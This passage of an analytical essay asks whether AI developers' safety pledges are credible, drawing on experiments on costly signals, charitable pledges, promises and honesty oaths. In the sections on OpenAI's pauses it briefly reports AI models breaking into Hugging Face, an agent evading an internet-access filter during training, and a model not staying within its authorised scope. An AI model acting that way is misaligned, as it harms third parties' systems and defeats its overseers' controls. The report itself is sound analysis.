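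The last result is weaker than it looks. In both the tied-hands and the reducible-cost experiments, X ends up losing the stated cost if it doesn't fulfil its threat and nothing if it does. Participants rated the two signals about equally at a cost of 2 and almost identically at 10. Reducible costs seemed more effective mainly because the costless version of that signal started from a much lower rating.

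When the cost is zero, all four signals give X the same incentives, but their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. This gap is larger than the effect of raising the cost from 0 to 10 in three of the four experiments. Wording may therefore affect a signal's credibility at least as much as its cost does, and companies choose the wording of their own commitments.

Participants had nothing at stake, and they were judging threats of war, so the results may not carry over to legislators reading a safety pledge. There is some evidence that experienced politicians respond in a broadly similar way. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament and found that both tied hands and sunk costs affected how resolved they thought a leader was. But in an earlier experiment by Quek that used a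 game rather than a story, the signal was informative, because people playing a resolved sender were more likely to sink costs, yet those receiving it were no more likely to back down.

### What a company loses by breaking its word

An unenforced pledge constrains a company only if somebody reacts when the company breaks it. The closest thing to enforcement is liability for deceptive claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, which may include advertising safeguards that a company does not have. The Cato Institute argues that publishing the Joint Commitment of 2026 could let the FTC punish signatories that break it. But nobody has tested this in court, and Cato asks whether a favourable audit would protect a company and whether the penalties would go beyond fines.

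A vague promise is harder to prove broken than a precise one, so legal exposure gives companies a reason to write vaguely. This applies even to companies that intend to keep their promises, since their lawyers may worry about honest mistakes.

A company that breaks a safety commitment can also lose staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) names four people responsible for ethics, safety or alignment who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave if the company did not pause some of its work. That is plausible, but Axios does not report why the four left, so their departures don't establish that broken promises drive people away. The threat of departures is also weaker at a company whose staff don't care about safety, so an opportunistic company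 could avoid much of it by hiring such people.

The evidence on customers is weaker still. The blog post *I Was Wrong About Anthropic* reports that Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store and removals of ChatGPT rose by 295 per cent after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. If those figures are right, some customers rewarded a company for keeping a restriction. The post also puts Anthropic's annual revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $30 billion by April 2026. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge between those dates. Customers clearly did not abandon the company, though its revenue might have grown even faster if it had kept the pledge.

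A breach could also lead to stricter laws for the whole industry, so the company that broke its word would bear only part of the burden. Governments can also hurt a single developer, and Cato cites export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as an example of a market ban in practice. But Cato warns that the Joint Commitment sets no clear limits on when the government may intervene. A company has less reason to keep its promises if it might be penalized anyway. In the Pentagon dispute, the government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop a restriction.

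### Claude in 2022

Companies sometimes visibly sacrifice something for safety, and observers can then ask whether an opportunist would have done the same. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it that year. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company decided to use the model for safety research and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

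Imbrie, Daniels and Toner read this as restraint. They argued that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed that it was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that followed ChatGPT. They treated the lost revenue as an installment cost. Toner was then on the board of OpenAI, and the report criticised the company's launch of ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, drawing on a *New Yorker* article, recounts that the report led to a confrontation between her and Altman, who allegedly then tried to have her removed from the board.

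Lost revenue is good evidence of restraint only if the company had a product ready to sell. If Claude still needed months of work, a company that cared only about profit would also have waited and lost little. Money may also have influenced when Anthropic eventually released Claude. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Core views on AI safety* recalled that Anthropic first deployed Claude in a limited way about two months after its biggest funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt, and about a month before Google invested. Another commenter doubted that Anthropic needed the money.

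In March 2023 Anthropic still only planned to make commitments that outsiders could check, so the delay did not fulfill a public pledge either. It is evidence about the company's disposition in 2022, and most of that evidence comes from Anthropic's own account.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic published a detailed report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company judged that a broad release would be irresponsible because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security weaknesses. Anthropic gave selected technology companies access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could strengthen their defences before other developers built similar models.

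Limiting access is stronger evidence than the 2022 delay, because Anthropic clearly had a working model that outsiders wanted to use, and it gave up sales that an opportunist might have been eager to make. But an opportunist could also have limited access for fear of being sued if a customer used the model to break into a bank.

Altman called the restricted release "fear-based marketing", according to Axios. As the head of a rival company he had reason to belittle it, but withholding a model can impress people. *A Model Too Powerful to Release*, an article by the lawyer Forrest, treats the existence of such a model as sufficient reason to stop calling AI "hype". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has also accused Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle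 amid growing competition in sector*. If the publicity was worth more than the lost sales, withholding the model cost Anthropic nothing overall, and an opportunist would have done it too.

Withholding a model from the public also leaves its developer free to keep using it. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the greater danger may come before public release, when a company uses AI internally to automate its own research. On that view, Anthropic gave up some revenue but kept the internal use that matters most for safety.

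### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was pausing some work on its models. It had already slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. Altman presented the pause as follow-through, writing that the company had "always said we would take action" if capabilities got ahead of safety. Axios reports that Toner, a former board member, called the pause a positive sign.

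OpenAI had other reasons to pause. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Altman acknowledged that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". A model that may attack other people's systems is hard to sell and could expose the company to legal claims. OpenAI was also preparing to go public. A pause could worry investors by delaying revenue, or reassure them by making another incident less likely. The government may also have pressed OpenAI to pause. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that officials had raised security concerns about an earlier model, GPT-5.6. If OpenAI was complying with a similar private request, outsiders may mistake its compliance for voluntary restraint.

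A pause can also be informative without being costly if the company is bound in advance to a rule about when it will pause. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) examines states that commit to a signalling rule before they know how resolved they will be. The costly act then need not cost enough to discourage imitators, because the rule gives it its meaning. Under some conditions, the absence of a costly act even shows greater resolve.

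Something similar could apply to AI developers. In the week before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a report concluding that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. If both companies were bound to pause whenever their safeguards fell short, Anthropic's decision to continue would suggest that its safeguards were better. But each company wrote its own rule, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework at the time of the pause, so an observer cannot tell whether the companies acted differently because of their safeguards or because of their rules.

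OpenAI went further in September, pausing most work with its most capable models after an agent evaded a filter on internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

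Giving up a flagship release is expensive, and OpenAI may well have done it out of concern for the public. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a defective product that could damage customers' systems as well as other people's, so even an opportunist would have good commercial reasons to hold it back. Mythos Preview is a better test of restraint in this respect, because the danger Anthropic described came from a model that would do what its users asked.

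## Experiments on charitable pledges: who pledges and who pays

Outsiders see an AI developer make a given promise only once, so they can't find out what it would have done if asked differently. Researchers who study charities can put different requests to hundreds of people and count who pays. Companies may pledge for different reasons than donors do, but these experiments measure how often people who could have acted at once act later, which matters to any observer.

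Almost every charity accepts pledges, such as phone pledges to public radio stations and gifts in wills that donors can still change. Donors leave many of these pledges unpaid. In *The Pledging Puzzle*, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021) asked why charities accept them instead of insisting on immediate payment. Someone who is happy to give today gains nothing by waiting, and someone who doesn't want to give can use a pledge to get out of an awkward conversation. Pledges should therefore raise little extra money and might even lose some. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia argue that pledges help a charity identify undecided people, so that it can try to persuade them before the payment is due.

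### Why anyone would pledge

Andreoni and Serra-Garcia built their model by adding one motive at a time. A charity asks for a fixed gift, here $5. Some people value the satisfaction of giving at more than $5 and others at less, and everyone discounts the future a little. To make the differences visible, suppose that a dollar next week is worth 90 cents today, a much steeper discount than is realistic.

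In the simplest version, people feel all the satisfaction when they pay. Someone who values a $5 gift at $6 gains $1 by giving today. They give today because the same gain next week is worth only 90 cents to them now. Someone who values the gift at $4 would lose by giving on either date, so they refuse. Nobody pledges, so this version can't explain why charities receive pledges.

Suppose instead that people feel part of the satisfaction of giving when they decide to give. Let *v* be the value of the gift to the giver divided by its cost, γ the share of the satisfaction felt at the decision, and δ the weight people put on next week. Per dollar given, giving now is worth *v* − 1, and pledging is worth (γ + δ(1 − γ))*v* − δ. If γ is one half and δ is 0.9, someone who values a $5 gift at $4.80 would lose 20 cents by giving today. If they pledge, they feel $2.40 of satisfaction now and another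 $2.40 next week, which counts as $2.16. The $5 payment counts as $4.50, so the pledge is worth 6 cents and they make it sincerely. Most people who would have given today also prefer to pledge, because they enjoy half the satisfaction now and put off the whole cost.

If nobody reconsiders, this version predicts that people keep every pledge, which is clearly wrong. In an online appendix, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia work out what happens when people do reconsider. The person who values the gift at $6 pledges, because a pledge is worth $1.20 and giving today is worth only $1. A week later, this person has already enjoyed $3 of the satisfaction and would rather not pay $5 for the remaining $3. Unless breaking the pledge is unpleasant, the charity loses a gift it would have received by asking for the money immediately.

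The next motive is social pressure, which explains insincere pledges. Refusing a request is embarrassing, and breaking a pledge is at least as embarrassing but happens later. If refusing feels like losing $1 and reneging feels like losing $1.05, the $1.05 counts as about 95 cents from a week away, so someone with no intention of giving will pledge. If reneging feels like losing $1.20, it counts as $1.08, and the same person refuses at once. But with this motive added, the model predicts that everyone willing to give will pledge first, and in reality many people give on the spot.

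The last motive is concern for one's image. People like others to think them generous, and they like to think it themselves. Paying now makes the best impression because it costs more than promising to pay later. If everyone else pledged, the most generous person could stand out by paying immediately, so some people will always do so. With this motive included, people sort themselves by how much they value giving:

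| Value placed on giving | What the person does |
|---|---|
| High | Gives now |
| Middle | Pledges and pays |
| Low | Refuses, or pledges and reneges |

People who place a low value on giving either refuse to pledge or pledge and later renege. Which they do depends on how much they mind saying no now and breaking their word later, not on how generous they are. Until the payment is due, nobody can tell which pledgers will pay. The charity can infer only that a pledger is probably not one of its keenest supporters, since those supporters would have paid already.

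### Who is left among the pledgers

Andreoni and Serra-Garcia tested the model on 512 students at the University of California, San Diego, who were due to attend two sessions exactly a week apart. In the first session, an experimenter presented GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households in Africa, and asked each student to donate $5 of their participation payment. One group could give now or refuse, another could pledge or refuse, and a third could give now, pledge or refuse. Those who pledged selected "Yes, I'd like to donate $5 next week", with a note that they would make their final decision then. At the second session, they confirmed or withdrew the pledge.

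| | Give now only | Pledge only | Pledge or give now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students at the start | 179 | 118 | 215 |
| Gave at once | 30.9% | – | 21.3% |
| Pledged | – | 65.5% | 48.2% |
| Refused | 69.1% | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Share of pledgers who reneged | – | 46.9% | 70.8% |
| Gave in the end | 30.9% | 34.8% | 35.4% |

The percentages leave out the 8 per cent of students who missed the second session. The last two rows also exclude the effect of thank-you notes that some pledgers received. Pledges more than doubled the number of people who said yes at first, but they raised final giving by only about four percentage points, which could be due to chance.

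How well a pledge predicted payment depended on the students' other options. When students could only pledge or refuse, 53 per cent of pledgers paid, compared with 29 per cent when they could also have paid on the spot. This gap could have arisen even if the option to pay immediately made no one less reliable. Of every 100 students in the pledge-only group, about 65 pledged and 35 paid. If the 21 keenest had paid at once instead, 44 pledgers would have remained, and about 14 of them would have paid later. That is a little over 30 per cent, close to the 29 per cent that Andreoni and Serra-Garcia observed.

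Their model also gives a second reason to expect more reneging when people can give now. Paying a pledge later looks less generous if the person passed up the chance to pay at once, so it does less for their image, and some people who would otherwise have only just chosen to pay will renege. The experiment provides little evidence of this. Of those who said yes, 48.6 per cent reneged when they could have given at once, compared with 46.9 per cent when they could only pledge, counting immediate givers as people who said yes and kept their word.

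The comparison rests on only 32 unthanked students who pledged in the pledge-only group and 24 in the group with all three options. A difference in reneging rates as large as theirs would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. The payment schedule may also have encouraged pledging. Students in both pledging groups received $6 at the first session and $20 at the second, so giving now took most of that day's money, while a pledge took only a quarter of the next week's. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia tried equal payments of $15 in the give-now group and found that donations hardly changed, but they didn't test equal payments in the group that chose between giving now and pledging.

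Li, Zang and Niu (2025), in *I swear, I would like to donate later*, used nearly the same pledge in China and the United States. When Chinese students could only pledge or refuse, 81 of 139 pledgers paid, or 58 per cent. In another experiment, students could also give immediately, and 26 of 44 pledgers paid, or 59 per cent. The two experiments were months apart and used different charities, so they don't directly test selection, but the similar payment rates show no sign of it. Americans recruited online behaved more like the San Diego students. They could give $1 immediately, and of the 29 who pledged instead, only 11 later paid.

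### What a thank-you note changed

Andreoni and Serra-Garcia emailed thank-you notes to a random selection of pledgers on the day they pledged. When students could have given immediately, the notes reduced reneging from 70.8 to 47.9 per cent. Including immediate gifts, about 46 per cent of this group eventually gave, 15 percentage points more than in the group that could only give immediately. When students could only pledge or refuse, the notes reduced reneging only slightly, from 46.9 to 42.5 per cent.

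In the model, being thanked makes breaking a pledge more unpleasant, so some people who had planned to renege now prefer to pay. The effect should be larger when people can give immediately, because a larger share of those who still pledge plan to renege. A survey at the end of the second session supports this explanation. Thanked pledgers who could have given immediately reported feeling more pressure to donate, but they didn't like the charity any less. But they answered after deciding whether to pay, so the decision may have affected their answers.

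The size of the thank-you note's effect is uncertain. Of the 24 pledgers who received no note, 17 reneged (71 per cent), compared with 34 of the 71 who received one (48 per cent). If three more of the 24 had paid, their rate would have been 58 per cent. But the notes were assigned at random, so selection can't explain the difference. If the effect is real, an observer judging whether a pledge will be kept needs to know how people will treat the pledger afterwards, as well as what the pledger said.

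The wording of a pledge can also affect whether people keep it. In one experiment, Li and colleagues asked Chinese students who had already pledged to confirm their pledge, adding the words "I swear" for half of them. Of those who swore, 74 per cent paid, compared with 49 per cent of the others. In a separate experiment, students saw the wording before choosing whether to pledge, give immediately or refuse. With "I swear" in the pledge, the share who pledged fell from 25 to 17 per cent, while the share who gave immediately rose from 42 to 54 per cent. Refusals hardly changed. Apparently, some students who would have made a casual pledge preferred to give immediately rather than swear to give later.

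### Keeping a way out

A broken pledge may come from someone who never meant to pay, or from someone who meant to and then changed their mind. *Time-Inconsistent Charitable Giving* (Andreoni and Serra-Garcia, 2016), an earlier paper that draws partly on the same data, helps to separate these cases. It includes another group of 179 students, who decided in the first session whether to give $5 in the second and could not change their decision. In this group 45 per cent gave, compared with 31 per cent of those who were asked to give immediately. When students could still withdraw, 65 per cent said yes but only 36 per cent paid, even with the thanked pledgers included, so the binding promise raised more money.

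Discounting explains why some people will agree today to give next week, even though they would refuse to give today. Suppose refusing now feels like losing $1, and giving would leave someone $1.05 worse off even after the satisfaction of helping. They would refuse to give today. But a $1.05 loss a week away feels like a loss of about 95 cents today, so they agree to give next week. When next week comes, they would again rather refuse. If they foresee this, they will want a promise they can take back.

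To test whether people foresee it, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia asked 183 other students in the first session whether they would give $5 in the second, then asked them again in the second session. A random draw decided which answer counted. Students could choose in the first session to give that day's answer a 90 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of counting, or say that they didn't mind. Someone worried about their weak will should choose 90 per cent, and someone who wanted a way out should choose 10.

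Of the 163 students who returned, 37 first said yes and then no. About 65 per cent of these had chosen a 10 per cent chance that their first answer would count, and 19 per cent had chosen a 90 per cent chance. This suggests that most of them expected to change their minds and wanted the later decision to prevail. Another 23 students first said no and then yes. About half of them had tried to bind themselves to the refusal, as if they expected to find giving hard to resist. These groups are small, but an observer can learn more from the choice of odds than from the "yes" alone, and has reason to put less trust in a promise when the person could have made it more binding and preferred not to.

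### Promises on Danish doorsteps

Laboratory pledgers who wanted to renege had to return a week later and tell an experimenter that they had changed their minds, but in ordinary fundraising people can renege by doing nothing. Fosgaard and Soetevent (2018), in *Promises Undone*, studied this with the Danish Refugee Council, whose volunteers collected money door to door in Copenhagen in November 2016. Their main data cover 6,973 addresses. Somebody was at home at 3,197, and 2,409 households gave or promised something. Most gave cash, but people could also pay by mobile phone, either during the visit or later, and 327 said they would pay later.

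About two-thirds of those 327 never paid. The charity received between 94 and 116 of the promised payments. The exact number is uncertain because Fosgaard and Soetevent could not match every payment to a household. Nearly all the phone payments arrived on the day of the collection, and a seven-day deadline made no noticeable difference. Like the San Diego pledgers who could have given at once, these people had chosen not to pay while the collector was in front of them.

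Fosgaard and Soetevent also varied how firmly people committed themselves. Some volunteers accepted the promise to pay later without asking for an amount. Others asked how much the person intended to give, and a third group also wrote the amount on a flyer, signed it and handed it back. On average, people kept 23 per cent of promises with no named amount, 29 per cent with a spoken amount and 36 per cent with a written one. Only the difference between 23 and 36 per cent came close to statistical significance.

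Their model explains why firmer pledges may also be smaller. People choose an amount to promise and later an amount to pay. A larger promise improves their image at once, but falling short of it is unpleasant later. One example is a person who would give 50 kroner on the spot with nobody watching, cares moderately about image, and discounts the later payment by 10 per cent. If falling short is only mildly unpleasant, in the model this person promises 81 kroner and pays 66. If it is ten times as unpleasant, the promise falls to 76 kroner and the payment rises to 74. A charity that judged its campaign by the promises would think the firmer pledge had done worse, even though it raised more.

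The amounts people promised in Copenhagen differed in the direction the model predicts. They promised an average of 85 kroner when they only had to say the amount and 57 when the volunteer wrote it down. But those who said they would pay later paid an average of 22 kroner with a spoken amount, 23 with a written one, and 16 without a named amount. These payment averages include people who paid nothing, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

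When volunteers asked people to name an amount, about 45 per cent declined. In the group asked to say an amount aloud, those who declined later paid only about 5 kroner on average. These refusals make the effect of firm pledges hard to measure, because people who name an amount may have been more willing to pay from the start.

The volunteers were another source of uncertainty. Fosgaard and Soetevent discarded 3,007 of 9,980 records, mostly because volunteers reported not following the instructions. Fewer households refused to give when volunteers were told to ask for an amount, even though they asked only after the household had agreed to donate. The extra instructions may have made those volunteers keener or more persuasive.

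### Pledges that other people can see

The Danish donors made their promises in front of one collector and could break them in private. *Viral Altruism?* (Lacetera, Macis and Mele, 2016) studied a social-media application that broadcast users' donation activity to their contacts. According to Andreoni and Serra-Garcia's summary, users seldom made these visible pledges but often fulfilled them. Users who broadcast their pledges were also more likely to donate. However, Lacetera and colleagues noticed that some people appeared to broadcast a pledge to look generous and then delete it without paying.

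The users had chosen whether to broadcast their pledges, so those who did may already have been more willing to donate. A user's contacts also pledged more after the user had broadcast a pledge. When Lacetera and colleagues randomised the broadcasting of initial pledges, the results suggested that the contacts had pledged because they resembled the user, and probably not because of the broadcast. The campaigns reached about 6.4 million users and attracted many clicks and "likes", but only 30 donations. In a survey experiment, the application's fee and its role as an intermediary accounted for part of the low donation rate.

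Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Sutan and colleagues (2018) in which both public and private pledges reduced donations when people knew how much money they would have. The high rate of payment on the social-media application could mean that visibility made users keep their word, or that few users would pledge publicly unless they already meant to pay.

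## Experiments on promises and oaths: do they change conduct, and can others read them?

The donation experiments mostly measured how often people keep a pledge, which doesn't show whether pledging changes what they do. To test that, experimenters can let some people make a promise and give others the same decision without one.

### Promising to roll a die

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had students in California play a game in pairs. Player A can stay out, in which case both get $5. If A goes in, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die, which gives B $10 and A a five-in-six chance of $12. If A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B was selfish or the roll was unlucky. A selfish B would take the $14, so an A who foresaw this would stay out.

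In some sessions, B could first send A a written note. Notes raised the share of Bs who chose to roll from 44 to 67 per cent, and from 25 to 49 per cent when staying out paid each player $7. More As also went in when B could send a note. Notes from A to B had no such effect, presumably because A had nothing to promise.

Promises in this game both predicted what people would do and changed it. In the $7 version, 20 of the 24 Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 4 of the other 25. Some of those 20 would have rolled anyway and were just stating their intention. But judging by the sessions without notes, only about 12 of the 49 Bs would have rolled if they couldn't write to A. Even if all 12 were among the 20 who promised and rolled, the other eight or so would not have rolled without the chance to write. The samples are small, so eight is a rough figure.

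*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the game whose results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. The repeat used a double-blind procedure, designed to remove any wish to look good to the experimenters as a motive for keeping promises.

### Guilt, or keeping one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt at letting other people down. Suppose B thinks that A puts the probability of a roll at *q*. A roll is worth $10 to A on average, so B thinks A expects 10*q* dollars. Taking the $14 disappoints A by that amount, and B feels guilt worth γ × 10*q*, where γ measures how sensitive B is to guilt. B therefore rolls if

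14 − 10γ*q* < 10

If B has a γ of 0.6 and thinks A puts the chance of a roll at 50 per cent, the guilt from not rolling is equivalent to losing $3. That is less than the extra $4 B gets by not rolling, so B takes the money. If B thinks a promise has raised A's estimate to 80 per cent, the guilt is equivalent to losing $4.80, so B rolls.

To test this, Charness and Dufwenberg paid Bs for accurate guesses about what As expected. In the $5 sessions with notes from B, Bs who rolled guessed on average that As saw a 73 per cent chance of a roll, while Bs who took the money guessed 45 per cent. A similar gap appeared in every version of the game. But someone who has already decided to roll may assume that others expect it, so the decision could have shaped the guess.

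*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separates a promise from the expectations it creates. Vanberg had 192 students in Jena exchange short messages in pairs before anyone knew which of them would decide. A computer then picked one student in each pair to choose between the same payoffs as B, in euros. In half the pairs, it also gave this decider a new partner. The new partner didn't know about the switch, but the decider did and could read the new partner's earlier messages. Some deciders therefore faced a person who expected a roll because somebody else had promised one.

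If people act only to avoid disappointing others, they should honour a stranger's promise as readily as their own. They didn't. The table gives the share of deciders who rolled:

| | Original partner | New partner, who had received a promise | New partner, who had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decider had promised to roll** | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| **Decider had not promised** | 52% | 54% | 56% |

Deciders rolled more often only when they faced the person they had made a promise to. Yet they thought that a new partner who had received a promise from someone else expected a roll almost as strongly as their own partner would have. Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping their word for its own sake.

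Guilt may still play a part. Vanberg's deciders were more likely to roll the more they thought their partner expected it, although their decision may again have shaped their guess. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) later let players send only a bare, ready-made promise or nothing. Players behaved much as they did when they couldn't send messages, which is odd if people simply dislike breaking their word.

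The two explanations have different implications for AI companies' pledges. If people keep promises to avoid the guilt of disappointing others, a company has less reason to keep a pledge that nobody believes, because it expects to disappoint no one by breaking it. If people keep their word for its own sake, public scepticism weakens the pledge less, but the pledge may bind only the person who made it.

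### Paying to keep a promise

In most of these games, people choose whether to promise, and honest people may do so more often. Woike and Kanngiesser (2019), in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, gave everyone a reason to promise, including people who meant to cheat. Workers on an online labour market could take 5 cents, or take 15 cents and promise to return 5 of them at the end of a survey. Nobody would force them to return the money, so they would earn the most by promising and then keeping all 15 cents.

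Ninety-five per cent of the workers who took the larger sum and typed "I promise" returned the money. Clicking a ready-made promise worked about as well, at 94 per cent, which casts some doubt on the result in *Broken Promises*. When the experimenters asked for the money back without mentioning a promise, 74 per cent returned it. When they only said that workers could return some money if they liked, 33 per cent did.

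A few workers refused the larger sum, and refusals were more common when it came with a promise. Those who refused the promise may have expected to break it, but they were too few to explain the result. Even if we count everyone who refused as having paid nothing back, about 80 per cent of those offered the typed promise returned the money, compared with 31 per cent of those who were free to choose.

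Woike and Kanngiesser then made breaking the promise easier. They stopped reminding workers of it and gave half of them a cover story for not paying. These workers silently guessed a digit and owed nothing if it matched one on the screen, so the experimenters couldn't tell a lucky guesser from a cheat. In this study, 73 per cent of promisers paid, against 34 per cent of workers who hadn't promised. The cover story lowered repayment only slightly more than lucky guesses would explain.

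Donors in San Diego and Copenhagen were much less reliable than the online workers. The donors had promised a gift and got nothing in return, while the workers were paid extra for promising and had to follow through in the same session. A company that makes a safety pledge may, like the workers, gain something immediately, such as goodwill or lighter regulation, but like the donors, it can have to follow through later, sometimes by years.

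Woike and Kanngiesser also asked other workers to estimate the repayment rates, and paid them more for accurate answers. When no promise was involved, these workers guessed 30 per cent, close to the true figure of 33. For typed promises they guessed 58 per cent when the true figure was 95, so they badly underestimated the effect of a promise. Distrust of promises can therefore be as mistaken as trust, at least when an individual makes the promise and only a few cents are at stake.

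### Which oaths work

Vague oaths seem to change conduct less than specific ones. In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) tested 21 oaths of honesty on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then reported their income and paid 35 per cent of the reported amount as a tax that went to the Red Cross. They could under-report without penalty.

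Without an oath, people declared 82.3 per cent of their income on average. With one, they declared 86.2 per cent. This is a small rise, but most people were honest anyway, so an oath could improve the behaviour of only a minority. These are the results for some of the wordings:

| Oath | Average share of income declared |
|---|---|
| None | 82.3% |
| Plain declaration of honesty | 85.0% |
| Declaration that names the act of reporting income from the task | 89.7% |
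| Declaration, plus a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% |
| Declaration, plus a statement that dishonest reporting is fraudulent | 88.2% |
| Declaration, plus "I am an honest person" | 84.7% |
| Declaration sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% |
| Declaration "to earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% |

Of the people who took the most effective oath, which named the act, 18.5 per cent under-reported, compared with 31.3 per cent of those who took no oath. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that people cheat more easily when they can tell themselves that they aren't really cheating, and that a precise oath makes this harder. Appeals to honour, character and trust still let people make that excuse. Shaul Shalvi, a behavioural economist who did not take part in the study, similarly said in Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* that subtle hints are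 not enough.

The evidence that wording matters is weaker than the table suggests. Ten of the 21 oaths clearly beat having no oath, but none clearly beat the plain declaration once Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. They also didn't test whether a reminder of the rules without a promise would have worked as well. Experts also can't easily tell in advance which wordings will work. The project's researchers had helped choose the oaths, but their forecasts of which would do best had almost no correlation with the results.

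Timing had a modest effect. People who took the oath just before reporting their income declared 87.4 per cent of it, and those who took it before starting the sorting task declared 85.0 per cent. The delay was only as long as the task, whereas AI developers made their first White House commitments in 2023 and some of the decisions those commitments bear on came years later.

Other experiments also suggest modest benefits. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a small average improvement in honesty across several studies, but in one of them the oath made people less honest. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath reduced the share of dishonest messages from 56 to 41 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The reduction was mainly in lies that benefited the sender at the receiver's expense.

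### What wording gives away

Zickfeld and colleagues decided which oath each person took. A company drafts its own pledge, so observers may learn something about the company from the wording, which may also influence the company. The wording could be informative if opportunists dislike lying outright, because they would then look for a statement that sounds like a promise but that they can later defend as true.

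Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder's *Malleable Lies* (2019) tests this idea on a television game show with large prizes, whose contestants talk to each other and then play a version of the prisoner's dilemma. It sorts their statements in two ways, by whether they are explicit or implicit and by whether they carry a condition. An AI developer could make all four kinds of statement about the same act:

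| | No condition | With a condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | "We will not release the model before outside testers have finished." | "We will not release it before then if our rivals also wait." |
| **Implicit** | "We believe outside testing should come before release." | "If everyone waited for outside tests, the public would be safer." |

A developer that releases the model untested has clearly broken the first promise. It can defend the conditional promise by pointing to a rival that didn't wait, and it can defend the two implicit statements by saying it still believes them. On the show, contestants who made conditional or implicit statements were less likely to cooperate. Turmunkh and colleagues conclude that an observer can judge cheap talk by how easily the speaker could reinterpret it afterwards.

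Woike and Kanngiesser object that some of these statements, such as a wish that both players would cooperate, aren't promises. This matters for explaining the contestants' behaviour, but the mix of statements helps an observer of AI companies, who often has to decide whether a statement is a promise. Altman, for example, implicitly agreed that developers should pace the frontier and explicitly committed to admitting outside evaluators.

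Companies have honest reasons to hedge that contestants on the show don't, such as legal risk and the futility of slowing down alone, so a hedge in a company's pledge is weaker evidence of bad intentions. It is stronger evidence when the company could easily do the thing alone, such as publishing a report. Hedging could also become a less useful clue if everyone learned to look for it, because opportunists willing to lie would switch to explicit promises.

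People may look for the wrong signs when judging whether a promise was kept. In *Promises and lies*, evaluators read written promises from an experiment and guessed whether the senders had kept them. They trusted longer promises more, but the broken promises were, if anything, longer, averaging 18 words against 13 for the kept ones.

Two better clues were available, but neither influenced the evaluators much. Of the broken promises, 58 per cent mentioned money, compared with 19 per cent of the kept ones, and the percentages that used "we" or "us" were almost the same as those for money. There were 36 kept promises and 26 broken ones, so about 15 of the 22 that mentioned money were broken, compared with 11 of the 40 that didn't. Sixty-two notes are too few to justify searching company pledges for the word "we", but the result is a reason not to assume that a long and friendly commitment is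 sincere.

### Pledging in groups and choosing to be watched

AI developers usually pledge in groups. Woike and Kanngiesser cite earlier research finding that promises work better between two people than in larger groups. Perhaps each member of a group feels less responsible for the outcome, or expects someone else to defect first.

International climate policy tries to limit the temptation to let others bear the cost through *pledge and review*. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and reports its progress for others to examine, but nobody penalises a country for missing its target. The Seoul commitments likewise let each company set its own thresholds. A review can expose broken pledges and remind those who pledged that others expect them to deliver. Experiments with individuals suggest that the reminder matters more than the risk of exposure. Woike and Kanngiesser's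 workers kept their promises almost as often when nobody could catch them, while Charness and Dufwenberg's players were more likely to cooperate when they thought their partner expected it. Neither effect would remove the temptation, which grows as pledges become more expensive to keep.

A company can also choose whether outsiders may check what it does. In *License to Cheat*, Gino, Krupka and Weber (2012) studied this choice in a laboratory contest where participants did a simple task and were paid according to whether they outscored an opponent. In one version, an experimenter verified every score. In another, no scores were verified, so participants could report whatever they liked. In the others, participants decided before the task whether to have their own scores verified.

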